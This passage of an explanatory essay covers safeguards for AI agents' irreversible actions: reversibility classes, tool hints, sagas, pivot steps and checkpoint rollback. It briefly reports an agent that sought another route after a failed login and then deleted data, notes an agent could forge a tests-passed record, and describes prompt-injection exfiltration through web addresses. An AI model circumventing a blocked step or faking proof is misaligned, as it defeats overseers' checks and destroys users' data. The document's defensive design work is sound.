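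Real systems may have several links of each kind, and then "the strong links fail first" can mean four different things. Helton and colleagues give a formula for each, along with the answer it should produce when every link has the same distribution of failure times. For two weak links and two strong links, those answers are:

| Assured safety is lost if | Probability |
|---|---|
| all strong links fail before any weak link | 1 in 6 |
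| any strong link fails before any weak link | 1 in 2 |
| all strong links fail before all weak links have failed | 1 in 2 |
| any strong link fails before all weak links have failed | 5 in 6 |

Which row applies depends on how the same four links are wired. If one melted weak link is enough to disable the system, and the signal gets through only when both strong links have failed, the chance that the signal gets through before the system is disabled is 1 in 6. If both weak links must melt and one failed strong link is enough, it is 5 in 6. With one link of each kind, all four definitions reduce to the formula above.

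*Margins Associated with Loss of Assured Safety for Systems* (Helton, Brooks and Sallaberry, 2018) calculates margins as well as probabilities, because a probability does not show how narrowly a design passes. One such margin is the time at which the strong links fail minus the time at which the weak links fail. A design whose weak link usually fails an hour before its strong link leaves more room for a wrong assumption about the fire than one with a gap of a minute, even if both have the same calculated probability.

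### Where the analogy with software stops

Burner sequencing carries over to software fairly directly. A burner's controls keep the fuel valve shut until they receive the required proof, and a server can likewise block a bulk deletion until there is a recent backup. The proof is often easier to fake in software, though. A flame detector responds to a real flame, but a software check often reads a record, such as a file stating that the tests have passed, and an agent with permission to edit the file can supply the proof itself. Plants have a similar problem because people can override an interlock, as an operator did before the 2004 Formosa Plastics explosion in Illinois.

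Weak links carry over less well to AI agents, because they depend on both parts being exposed to the same stress. A fire heats everything in the compartment, so engineers can put the two links side by side and choose melting points that determine which fails first. A mistaken command affects only the systems along its route, and at PocketOS the deletion never passed through the login check that had failed. The closest equivalent is to put the check inside the server that performs the deletion, so that every deletion has to go through it.

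Unlike a fire, the PocketOS agent also looked for another way in after the login failed. Engineers analyzing weak links can treat the stress as given and work out which part fails first, but an agent may respond to the first failure by trying another route. A refusal can even make the agent more likely to take a dangerous route, if it would never have looked for that route otherwise.

Designers of AI agents can use Sandia's method to reason about failure order, but they cannot use its numbers or yet calculate a percentage of their own. A laboratory can heat a batch of capacitors, record when each one melts and draw F_W from the results. An agent's mistakes do not lie on a single scale like temperature, and a new version of the model may make different ones, so nobody can yet plot the failure curve of a permission check.

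## Classifying an agent's actions by whether they can be undone

An interlock can hold back an irreversible call only if somebody has worked out which calls are irreversible. A tool's name is a poor guide to this. For example, closing a browser tab is harmless unless the page holds a draft the user hasn't saved, in which case the draft is lost. The problem also arises more often now. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites a count by Stein in which tools that change outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

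### Reversible actions in planning

Automated planning is the study of programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The field has an exact definition of a reversible action. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining ActionReversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, call an action *a* uniformly reversible over a set of states *S* if one sequence of actions π satisfies

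π(a(s)) = s

for every state *s* in *S* in which the agent can take *a*. In words, doing *a* and then π always leads back to the starting point.

Whether an action is reversible depends on the set of states *S*. Deleting a table is reversible over states with a current backup but may be irreversible over the others. A permissive that requires a current backup therefore keeps the agent in states where deletion is reversible.

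The definition also explains why overwriting is dangerous. If an agent replaces the text of two different files with the same new text, the files become identical, so no fixed sequence of steps can turn each back into what it was. Restoring them requires a copy of the old text, which somebody must make before the agent acts.

An undo can be too costly or too uncertain to rely on. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026) assign each action a cost and distinguish the lowest possible cost of recovery from the highest. In their example, a shopping agent can always reverse adding an item to a cart for one unit. Reversing an order that has shipped costs at least 12 units, because the agent must return the item (10), search for it again (1) and put it back in the cart (1). The item may also sell out before it reaches the cart, which forces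 another search. This can happen any number of times, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent ask a person before taking any action that lacks an acceptable limit on its worst-case recovery cost.

In tests on 1,871 actions from standard planning problems, the method found a finite worst-case cost for 383 and showed that 158 were irreversible, but could not classify 813. These problems are set in small artificial worlds with complete written rules, which no company has for its own systems.

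An agent may fail to undo an action even when a way to undo it exists. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested whether agents that operate a computer through its screen could return to earlier states. Even the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-CUA, had limited ability to do so. Explicit recovery strategies helped but did not fully solve the problem. Newer models may do better, but labeling an action as reversible because the agent can repair its own mistake requires testing that agent.

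Before 2025, several groups trained models to learn from experience which actions are reversible, instead of writing rules. According to *POLAR*, one group in 2017 trained agents to estimate whether they could reset their surroundings. Another, in 2021, trained a model to estimate which of two observations came first. If the order is always clear, as with an intact vase and a broken one, the change probably can't be reversed. These methods require many trials, which makes them impractical for actions such as deleting data from a company's live database.

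### Hints that tools declare

In practice, most of the available information comes from whoever wrote the tool. The Model Context Protocol lets the author of a tool attach four yes-or-no hints about its behaviour:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Value assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not change its environment | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool may destroy or overwrite something, and not only add to it | True |
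| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool may deal with outside parties, as a web search does | True |

The defaults are cautious. Software that follows them treats a tool without hints as one that may destroy data and reach outsiders.

Under the protocol, clients, the programs that connect agents to tools, must never base decisions on hints from untrusted servers. A malicious server can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. Justin Spahr-Summers, who helped create the protocol, asked during its design how a client could use a flag it could not trust, according to the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026). The designers compromised by calling every field a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. When safety depends on a claim being true, the blog recommends enforcing it through permissions or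 the software that runs the tool.

An honest author can also cause problems by leaving the hints out. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools on 195 randomly drawn servers and found no hints on 58.8% of the tools. Each server had hints on either all of its tools or none.

Even correct hints often have no effect. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the code of 41 open-source applications and developer kits that connect agents to tools. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive did not change how the software handled an ordinary call. They also calculated what would happen if all 41 asked a person before using any tool not marked as safe. In about 5.4% of the pairings between a destructive tool and an application, the tool would still run without approval because it was marked as safe. The figure rose to at least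 10.6% when they added destructive tools that their automatic search had missed.

The four hints also leave out most of what an interlock needs: whether an undo exists, who may perform it, what it costs and how long it stays available. "Idempotent" can mislead, since deleting a file counts as idempotent because repeating the deletion has no further effect, but the file is still gone. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) reports a census of 98,291 tools and concludes that the hints cannot fully express any of the properties software needs to keep a workflow's outside effects consistent.

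### Five classes, from R0 to R4

*Revisable by Design* (2026) proposes richer labels, sorting actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that a later action can compensate for, and those with no practical remedy. In *Can You Undo It?* (2026), Waghmare and Sufi use a similar scale but add a separate category for actions whose recovery needs outside help, and they have tested their version in more detail. The examples below come from their registry of labelled tools.

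| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since no outside state changes | Act | Viewing changes in Git |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify | Committing changes in Git |
| R2, compensable | A known further action with a bounded cost and an acceptable result | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Creating a database table |
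| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Removing changes from Git's staging area |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation is possible | Never act without explicit authorization | Running a command that changes a database |

R1 is the class of changes an agent may make without asking, so its conditions are strict. A complete record of the earlier state must exist. The *principal*, the person or agent whose authority is in question, must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

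The PocketOS deletion failed the second condition for Crane, because he could not restore Railway's copies himself, but it may have met that condition for Railway's engineers. Each label therefore has to specify the principal it applies to.

A tool's class can also depend on its *arguments*, the inputs the agent supplies. For example, a file editor normally overwrites the file, but it is harmless when it only previews a change. Waghmare and Sufi classify a tool by its broadest effect, then use written rules to lower the class for narrow, clearly identified inputs. The software checks the rules in order and applies the first that matches. If an input is missing or matches no rule, the original class stands.

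Writing these rules requires care. A database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes it. A rule that lowered the class of every SELECT command would sometimes let a change through as if it were a read.

A tool that is missing from the registry gets R4, unless it has hints from a trusted source. This default works like a fuel valve that closes when it loses power. If the people maintaining the registry forget to add a new tool, the agent has to stop and ask, which delays the work but protects the data. The default does not protect against a tool wrongly labeled R0.

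A company can lower a call to R1 by saving the earlier state first. It must declare what it will save, how to restore it and how long it will keep the copy, and the software must receive confirmation that the copy exists before the call runs. Without confirmation, the call returns to its original class. The classifier does not make the backup and cannot check whether the copy is complete. Saving a copy cannot lower the class of a disclosure.

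### Checking the labels

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers. It labels 333 of them R0, 115 R4, and only 88 as one of the three classes in between. Waghmare and Sufi wrote these labels with AI help and still describe them as drafts.

They found usable hints for 481 of the tools and translated them into classes. These classes differed from the registry's for 118 tools, or about a quarter. That figure understates the disagreement over tools that change something, because 280 of the 363 matches were R0 tools, which change nothing according to both sources. Of the 178 tools in R1 or above in the registry, only 83 got the same class from the hints. No combination of hints translates to R2, the compensable class, so none of the registry's 13 R2 tools matched. Ten tools listed as irreversible in the registry had a read-only hint.

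If a company required approval for tools rated R2 or higher, using the hints instead of the registry would remove the requirement for 20 tools and add it for 41, changing the decision for 61 in total. Nobody has established which source is right in these cases.

A review of 150 tools suggests that the registry may be too lenient. The reviewer, Sufi, rated 148 of them. His rating matched the registry's for 75 tools, was higher for 67 and was lower for six. The review is not independent, because Sufi is a co-author and, for 139 of the ratings, he approved an AI's suggestions in batches. Some of those suggestions were wrong. For example, one rated a browser search as harmless even though it has an option to write a file.

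The disagreements fell mostly in the middle of the scale. Sufi, a co-author of the scheme, agreed with 28 of the 34 R0 labels and 30 of the 34 R4 labels, but with only one of the 31 R1 labels, which cover changes the scheme would let an agent make without asking. He moved 15 of the others to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Part of the gap comes from an unclear rule about side effects. The registry's labels don't count incidental notifications, such as an automatic email to colleagues about a changed file, but a reviewer who counts them will say that other people have already seen the change.

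Waghmare and Sufi also ran 738 checks of their argument rules, and the software gave the expected class every time. They derived the expected classes from the same rules, so the checks show that the software follows the rules but not that the rules are right.

### Replaying recorded runs

To see how such labels would work in practice, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, on two public sets of test tasks. In 949 of the runs, the test designers had planted hostile instructions in material the agent read. The attack succeeded in 47 of those runs, and the researchers could identify the action that carried it out in 29 of the 47.

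Two of the policies compared matter most here. The simpler one requires approval for every write but never for a read. The other, a *session guard*, uses the R classes and also keeps a record of what the agent has done. Once the agent has read any data, the guard raises to R4 any call that could send data outside, unless the destination is on an approved list.

The session guard would have asked for approval before all 29 attack actions, and the simpler policy before 18. The 11 extra cases all came from tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, and the guard flagged them only because it counts opening a web page as a possible leak. Opening a page sends a request to the page's owner, and an attacker can trick an agent into putting private data in the web address. When the researchers treated opening a page as ordinary reading, the guard's score fell to 18. Twenty-nine cases are too few to show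 that the guard rarely misses an attack action.

The classes did not reduce the number of interruptions either. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the session guard would have prompted for approval 1,904 times and the simpler policy 1,895 times, about 1.6 times per run for each. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent completed its task, only 119 would have finished without a prompt under the guard, and 118 under the simpler policy. The finer scale did not provide its expected benefit of saving people from approving trivial changes, at least with a policy that requires approval for everything from R2 up.

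No agent in this study had a call refused. The researchers kept counting later calls in each recording, although a real refusal could have changed what the agent did next, as the failed login did at PocketOS.

### POLAR's reversibility score

A registry stores a class for each tool. *POLAR* instead searches for an undo sequence before each call that would change something, and gives the sequence a score from 0 to 1. A person called a curator first describes how each tool in a field, such as airline bookings, can be reversed. Each description is one of five types:

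| Type | What the curator declares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly reverses this one | *w* |
| T2 | The tool can reverse its own effect while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| T3 | Another tool compensates for this one at some loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | The tool uses something up for good | 0 |
| T5 | The tool affects the outside world, for example by sending an email | 0 |

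Here *w* is the curator's confidence in the description. A sequence's score is the lowest score of any step in it. The gate blocks the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

Suppose an agent plans to change a passenger's baggage and then the flight. The baggage change is T2 with a confidence of 0.99, and its condition holds, so it scores 0.99. The flight change is T3, because changing back costs a fare difference. With an invented confidence of 0.90 and a loss of 0.10, it scores 0.90 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.81. The lower score is 0.81, so the gate allows both changes. If the agent also planned to email the passenger a certificate, that step and the whole sequence would score 0.

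Taking the minimum makes sense because one irreversible step is enough to prevent recovery. But the result can depend on small judgements. If the curator had estimated the loss at 0.15, the flight change would have scored 0.765 and the gate would have blocked it. In a diagnostic run on airline tasks, 36.6% of decisions had an acceptable undo at a threshold of 0.80, but only 17.6% did at 0.85. The gate never carries out the undo or simulates the state after the call, so a high score reflects only the curator's estimate of recovery.

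The researchers tested the gate with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and business. Average task reward, which measures how well the agent completed the customer's task, rose in eight of the 18 combinations. Four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks. The two strongest, gpt-oss-120B and qwen3.5-27B, lost reward in five of their six combinations, by as much as 0.24 on shop tasks, where the gate often blocked returns and exchanges that customers may well have wanted. Companies now use agents far stronger than even these two models, so the losses are probably a better guide to current practice than the gains.

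Task reward does not measure prevented harm, because it can rise when the gate stops a weak agent from making a wrong but repairable change, and can fall when the gate blocks an irreversible change the customer asked for. Nobody labelled the 1,745 blocked decisions as harmful or harmless.

One comparison casts doubt on the scoring. No airline tool has a T1 description, so a version of the gate that accepted only T1 blocked almost every change. That version raised reward by 0.087, while the full version, run at the same stage, raised it by 0.080. The difference is well within the noise, so the search for undo sequences may have added no benefit over simply refusing changes.

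### Where restoration fails

Labels such as R1 are accurate only if the undo works when somebody needs it. Waghmare and Sufi tested several undo procedures on files, Git and the small database system SQLite. Some destroyed later work, and others only partly restored the earlier state.

Undoing an agent's action can erase work that other people did after it. Suppose an agent edits a shared document and a colleague then adds a paragraph. Restoring the copy from before the agent's edit removes the colleague's paragraph along with the agent's mistake. In all eight tests where researchers restored the whole file after a later edit, they lost the later edit. A *three-way merge*, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge left the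 file unchanged for a person to resolve.

Git produced a worse version of the same problem. The usual way to undo a commit, a saved set of changes, is to move the branch back by one commit. If a colleague had committed after the agent, this removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's, though the colleague's file stayed on disk.

Some undo commands were also incomplete. Stepping back worked for ordinary commits, but undoing a commit made during an unfinished merge left the repository without the markers that record a merge in progress. The registry labels commits R1, and that label needs an exception for this case. In SQLite, deleting a newly created table sometimes left an empty internal table behind, which does little harm and fits the registry's R2 label.

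In a more troubling SQLite test, somebody added a row to the new table before the researchers deleted the table. The row was lost, but the database matched its original state exactly, so the undo succeeded by the planning definition alone. A useful test has to check both that the mistake is gone and that later work is still there.

Disclosure is the hardest limit, because restoring a backup doesn't change what other people know. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that sends a supplier an offer and later withdraws it. The withdrawal succeeds, but the supplier has already acted on the offer, and the agent cannot reverse that. Sagas, which pair each step of a workflow with a compensating action, have the same limit. The only protection is to control whether and when the supplier sees the offer.

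## Ordering a task so that it can fail before the point of no return

A boiler's start-up sequence exposes many faults while there is little fuel to explode. Most agent tasks also allow some reordering of steps, so whoever plans the task can move the irreversible step towards the end and put the checks before it.

### A migration in a bad order

An invented online shop has 60,000 customers. It stores each delivery address as one line of text, and it wants separate fields for street, town and postcode. Database engineers call this kind of job a migration. The shop gives it to an agent, which draws up a plan:

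1. Connect to the database named in the configuration file.
2. Create a new table and split every address into it.
3. Delete the old address column.
4. Switch the shop's software to the new table.
5. Run the shop's tests.
6. Take a backup.

Each step follows sensibly from the one before, but the plan can leave some faults undiscovered until after the deletion at step 3. Suppose the agent's code drops the flat number from one address in a thousand. The tests at step 5 may expose the fault, but by then the agent has deleted the complete addresses. The backup at step 6 then saves the damaged version, overwriting the good backup if the shop keeps only one. Nor would anything in the plan reveal before the deletion that the configuration file names the wrong server.

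### Sagas

Database researchers dealt with half-finished tasks long before AI agents existed. A *transaction* is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. While it runs, it can hold on to data that other users need. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) observed in *SAGAS* that long transactions therefore delay the shorter, more common ones. They proposed breaking a long transaction into a *saga*, a sequence of short transactions that lets other users' transactions run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions make up for the part that ran.

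Call the steps T₁, T₂ and so on, and their compensations C₁, C₂ and so on. If the fourth step of a saga fails, the full sequence is

T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁.

The fourth step needs no compensation because a failed transaction leaves no changes. The compensations run in reverse because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

A drawback of sagas is that other people can see and use the intermediate states. For example, a courier could collect a label printed from an address that the saga is about to withdraw. The guarantee also requires every step to have a compensation. In the shop's plan, deleting the new table compensates for creating it, and the shop can switch its software back, but only an old backup, if there is one, can compensate for step 3.

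### The pivot step

*Global Scheduling for Flexible Transactions in Heterogeneous Distributed Database Systems* (Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava, 2001) sorts the steps of a task into three kinds. A *compensatable* step can be offset by a later transaction. A *retriable* step is certain to succeed if the system submits it enough times. A *pivot* step is neither compensatable nor retriable. The paper's example of a pivot is buying a non-refundable plane ticket, because the traveller cannot get the money back and retrying will not produce a seat on a full flight.

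The compensatable steps come first, then the pivot, then the retriable steps. If something fails before the pivot, the system compensates for the steps it has taken. Every step after the pivot will eventually succeed if retried, so the task can always finish. A task with two pivots can get stuck, because the second may fail when the first can no longer be undone.

In a bank transfer, the kinds of step involved mean that the withdrawal has to come before the deposit. The bank can compensate for a withdrawal by putting the money back, but it can't rely on retries to complete one, because the account may not hold enough money. A deposit will always succeed eventually, since accounts have no upper limit, but the recipient may spend the money before the bank can reclaim it.

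The rule developed over several papers. An early model by Elmagarmid, Leu and colleagues allowed compensatable and non-compensatable steps in the same transaction. *A transaction model for multidatabase systems* (Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues, 1992) used both compensation and retrying to recover from failures. Zhang and colleagues credit Mehrotra's group with limiting each transaction to one pivot. Zhang's model also allows fallbacks after the pivot. For example, if the traveller with the plane ticket cannot rent a car, the transaction can book a seat in a limousine instead.

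Agent designs don't always follow the rule. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to teams of agents and illustrates the method with a trip to Germany. The agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and the flight home, in that order. If both flights were non-refundable, the plan would have a pivot at each end, and the traveller could be left with a useless ticket if either hotel was full. It would be safer to reserve refundable rooms first and then buy both flights as one return ticket, so that the plan has only one pivot.

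The theory needs adjusting for agents because it counts a step as failed only when it doesn't run, while an agent's most damaging steps run successfully but are wrong. By the definitions above, deleting the address column is retriable, because the command will eventually succeed even if the server is down today. Yet the deletion is also the migration's point of no return. Before making such a deletion, an agent should finish every step whose result could change anyone's mind about it.

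### Two-phase commit

*Two-phase commit* is an alternative to sagas that keeps several databases consistent without compensation. In the first phase, a coordinator sends each database a request to prepare its change, and each one either rejects the request or guarantees that it can make the change. If they all give that guarantee, the coordinator instructs them to make the change in the second phase. If any database rejects the request, they all discard their changes. Every database can therefore reject the request before any change takes effect, which is the property an agent's task needs.

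Two-phase commit works less well across systems with different owners. According to Zhang and colleagues, some databases offer no prepared state that outsiders can see, and may abandon a change without asking the coordinator. Databases that do offer one can cause long delays, because after promising to commit they must wait for the coordinator's decision. Chang and Geng chose sagas instead because two-phase commit needs more coordination and can leave agents blocked. An agent would also make a poor coordinator, because it might spend minutes working out its next move, or crash, while the shop's customers waited for the database to release their records.

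An email service has no command for promising to send a message, but some businesses offer roughly that kind of promise. A hotel can hold a room, and a card company can reserve a sum before the shop collects it. An agent that secures all its holds before paying for anything gets most of the benefit of the first phase, as long as it finishes before the holds expire.

### The migration in a better order

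The shop could reorder its migration like this:

| Step | What a failure would reveal | Cost of failing here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the target: compare the server's name and customer count with the work order | The wrong server | A few minutes |
| 2. Take a backup and restore it on a separate server | An incomplete or unreadable backup | Under an hour |
| 3. Rehearse the whole migration on the restored copy | Addresses that do not split properly | Under an hour |
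| 4. Show an engineer the planned changes and how many rows each affects | A change larger than the shop asked for | Some of the engineer's time |
| 5. Migrate 600 customers and keep the old column | Faults that appear only in live use | A few late parcels |
| 6. Verify, migrate everyone else, then rename the old column | Forgotten programs that still read it | Errors until somebody restores the name |
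| 7. Delete the old column | – | Possibly the data |
| 8. Delete the rehearsal copy and update the documentation | – | Another attempt |

Testing the backup takes little extra work, because the agent can also use the restored copy for the rehearsal. The rehearsal should include the deletion, so that the agent runs that command once where it can do no harm.

During steps 5 and 6, the shop's software writes every new address to both the old column and the new table. Otherwise, returning to the old column would lose every change customers had made since the switch. The shop stops writing to the old column just before the renaming, so returning after that would require copying a few recent changes back.

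Renaming the column breaks the same programs that deleting it would, but an engineer can restore the name in seconds. Any program that still depends on the old name fails with an error as soon as it tries to use it. The shop should leave the column renamed for at least a month, because a program that prepares monthly invoices might not run before then.

The small first batch in step 5 catches common faults much better than rare ones. If a fault affects a fraction *f* of customers, the chance that a random batch of *n* customers includes at least one of them is

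1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

For the missing flat numbers, *f* is 1 in 1,000. A batch of 600 has only a 45% chance of including an affected customer, and the shop would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. Somebody would also have to notice the error. The rehearsal is better for catching this fault, because the agent can join the new fields back together for all 60,000 customers and compare each result with the original line. The batch is for catching faults that don't show up in a copy, such as a checkout page that rejects the new format.

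### Which check to run first

An agent that stops at the first failed check saves the time that the remaining checks would have taken. Suppose it has two independent checks to run before touching the live database. Confirming that the server has room for the new table takes 2 minutes and fails 20% of the time. The rehearsal takes 10 minutes and fails 50% of the time.

If the space check goes first, the agent always spends 2 minutes and goes on to the rehearsal 80% of the time, so the expected time is 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10 minutes. If the rehearsal goes first, the expected time is 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11 minutes. The space check should go first even though the rehearsal is much more likely to fail.

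The general rule is to divide the time each check takes by its probability of failure and start with the smallest result. Suppose one check takes time *a* and fails with probability *p*, and another takes time *b* and fails with probability *q*. Starting with the first check takes a + (1 − p)b on average, and starting with the second takes b + (1 − q)a. The first total is smaller exactly when a/p < b/q. In the example, the ratios are 2/0.2 = 10 and 10/0.5 = 20. The same comparison works for a longer list, since swapping any two neighbours in the wrong order always reduces the average time.

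The rule works only if the checks can run in any order, and often they can't. A 40-minute backup test that fails 2% of the time has a ratio of 2,000, so the rule would put it last, but it has to run before the rehearsal, which uses the restored copy. The target check has to come before anything that might write to the wrong server.

Every feasible check should run before the deletion, because a check that runs afterwards can only detect the loss. The order of the checks among themselves affects only how much time the agent wastes. An agent can skip items on a list, so something outside the model has to ensure that the checks run before the deletion.

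### Undoing a failed attempt

A repair is hard to rehearse when the fault exists only in a live service, so an agent may have to try the repair there and undo it if it makes matters worse. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a team of agents to repair cloud services this way. One agent detects a fault and another diagnoses it, but neither can change anything. A third carries out repairs in transactions of at most 20 commands, and a fourth undoes them if necessary.

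STRATUS records the state of the service before each transaction and then compares a severity score before and after:

μ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines.

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive numbers. If the score has not risen and the service has not crashed, the changes stay. Otherwise, the undo agent works backward through a list of the commands and restores what each one changed.

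In one of the paper's examples, an agent stops a service, installs a faulty version and restarts it. The score, where higher is worse, rises from 15 to 24 and then 30, and undoing the changes returns it to 15. In another example, moving work off a machine raises the score from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, and STRATUS keeps the change. STRATUS compares scores only at the end of a transaction, so a repair can make things worse before it succeeds.

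Chen and colleagues prove that the score between transactions never exceeds the score when the trouble began, because each transaction either ends with a score no higher than it started with or is undone. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that the undo restores the earlier state exactly. To make the second assumption hold, STRATUS rejects commands that have no undo and replaces some deletions with moves, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues admit that a perfect undo is hard to achieve for application data and outside services.

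The guarantee covers only the score between transactions, and customers were using the service during the transaction, while the score stood at 30. The score also measures only the service's health, not its data. If an agent deleted the shop's address column, no alert would sound until a program tried to read it, and the score would not trigger a rollback. STRATUS protects against that kind of loss by banning commands that have no undo.

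STRATUS repaired faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two sets of test problems. The tests used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3, which are far weaker than current models. Evidence from real use is scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of cloud reliability research, found several reports of agents working on live systems, but all came from the companies that had built the agents, and nobody had independently replicated them.

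A mistake may remain in the agent's notes even after a complete undo. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, built a data-analysis agent that works in short cycles of exploring, executing and checking. A cycle's results enter the agent's files and memory only if they pass the check. On 104 analysis tasks with Qwen3.5, the agent scored 74.6 against 64.0 for Claude Code, but it ran more than twice as many code steps. With GLM-5.2, the scores were closer, at 77.4 against 74.2.

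In a smaller but more relevant comparison, on one of the six subject areas, the agent's score fell from 90.0 to 78.3 when Sun and colleagues left failed steps in its files and memory. This shows that leftover errors spoil later analysis. The tasks involved no destructive actions, so the result doesn't show whether discarding failed steps would protect a live database.

### Keeping track of what has happened

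An agent can compensate for its steps only if it knows which ones it has taken, and models can lose track. Chang and Geng gave several models a scheduling problem in which a wedding guest called Pat has reached Boston's airport by 12:40 and an accident slows all nearby traffic at 1:00. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had Pat setting out for the airport just after 1:00, although Pat had already made that drive. SagaLLM avoids this error by logging completed steps outside the model.

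The evidence for SagaLLM as a whole is weak. Chang and Geng tested it in March 2025 on four scheduling problems and described individual cases without giving success rates. They write that only SagaLLM handled the traffic alert correctly, but they also call OpenAI o1's plan feasible.

*POLAR* includes a larger test of a simplified registry of compensating actions, modelled on SagaLLM's. The registry raised the average task reward in seven of 18 combinations of model and business and lowered it in the other 11, including all six with the two strongest models. As with POLAR's own gate, these rewards do not measure prevented harm.

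Deliberately restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint creates the same problem, because the agent forgets everything it did after the checkpoint. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe an agent that pays Bob $500 and then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls. The service sends a malformed reply, which crashes the agent. The software restores the agent to a point before the payment, and the agent pays Bob again.

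Banks guard against accidental repeats by ignoring a second request with the same reference number. An ordinary program can resend the same request, but a restored model writes a new one, often with a new number, so the bank treats it as a separate payment. Zheng and colleagues tested one fairly small model, Qwen3-32B, with simulated services. The agent repeated the outside action in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without. The researchers also reviewed 12 widely used agent frameworks and found none that ensures a tool call takes effect exactly once.

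Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also make a used permission usable again. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data by issuing a single-use token, and the agent uses it. If someone then restores the agent to the moment after the approval, it has the token again and can use it to delete a different customer's data. Reusing the token worked in both of Zheng and colleagues' attempts when the server checked only that the token was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used tokens.

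These results change what "retriable" requires. An agent can safely retry a step only if repeating it has no further effect, however the model words the repeated call. The shop's software could build each reference number from the task and step and store it before making the call. The copying step could skip any customer who already has a row in the new table. Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible calls and having a second model compare each new call with it. They have not evaluated this design, and the second model could also misjudge a call.

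Newer systems address parts of the problem. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a paper on the security of restoring agents, AgentRewind saves an agent's context and environment together, while Atomix and Cordon control when outside effects become final. Such abilities remain uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and calls rollback "the rarest capability". The survey covers published research, so it doesn't show how many commercial products can roll back.

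### How much of a task can be undone, and for how long

*Revisable by Design* defines a task's *reversibility ratio* as the share of its available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. The ratio is a simple measure of how easily an agent can change course. If the shop's agent has ten tools and only the deletion tool fits neither group, the ratio is 0.9.

The ratio is easy to calculate before a task starts, but it ignores the order of the steps. The shop's bad plan and its better one have the same ratio if the agent has the same ten tools. The ratio also ignores how often the agent uses each tool. According to the paper, the ratio implies that a run of *n* steps will include on average at least (1 − ratio) × *n* steps that are costly or impossible to reverse, but an agent that rarely uses its deletion tool would have fewer.

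The paper's experiment tested what an agent should do when its user changes their mind halfway through a task. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, each new instruction contradicted something the agent had already done. One method went back only as far as the earliest conflicting action, and another undid everything and started again. Their quality scores were 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5, a difference within the noise, but the first method discarded 0.8 completed actions per run and the second discarded 11.4. The paper also recommends deferring irreversible steps, but this advice follows from its definitions and was not tested, because the experiment did not compare different orders of steps.

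An undo can also expire if it depends on saved data that is later deleted. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of a command-line tool that carries out requests written in plain language. The tool changes files directly but saves the old version of each one, so a user who notices a mistake days later can still reverse it. The saved versions take up disk space, and the tool could discard the oldest when space runs short. It also blocks calls to outside services unless the user allows them.

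Gyawali and colleagues suggest that outside services state in each reply whether the caller can undo the action, how, and by when. A service that relies on others would pass back the earliest deadline. Suppose the shop's hosting company can restore a deleted database for 48 hours, but its storage supplier keeps the data for only 24. The hosting company would then give the shop a deadline of 24 hours. Any check on the deletion has to finish within that time, so a weekly report would not be enough. Gyawali and colleagues do not evaluate the proposal, and it depends on services agreeing to supply the deadlines.

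### Where a better order does not help

Some tasks begin with their irreversible step. An agent answering a complaint can do little useful except send the reply, and a laboratory agent may have only one tissue sample. The agent may be able to divide the step, by writing to one customer before writing to thousands, or by testing a corner of the sample first. A mail server that holds every message for ten minutes also gives the sender time to take it back.

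Rehearsals can mislead because they test a copy. Nobody is placing orders on the shop's restored database, so the rehearsal cannot show that splitting the addresses will freeze the checkout page at midday. Similarly, the valve at Port Arthur froze in a winter storm but later passed its test in warmer weather. A rehearsal may also send emails to real customers if the copy keeps the live settings.

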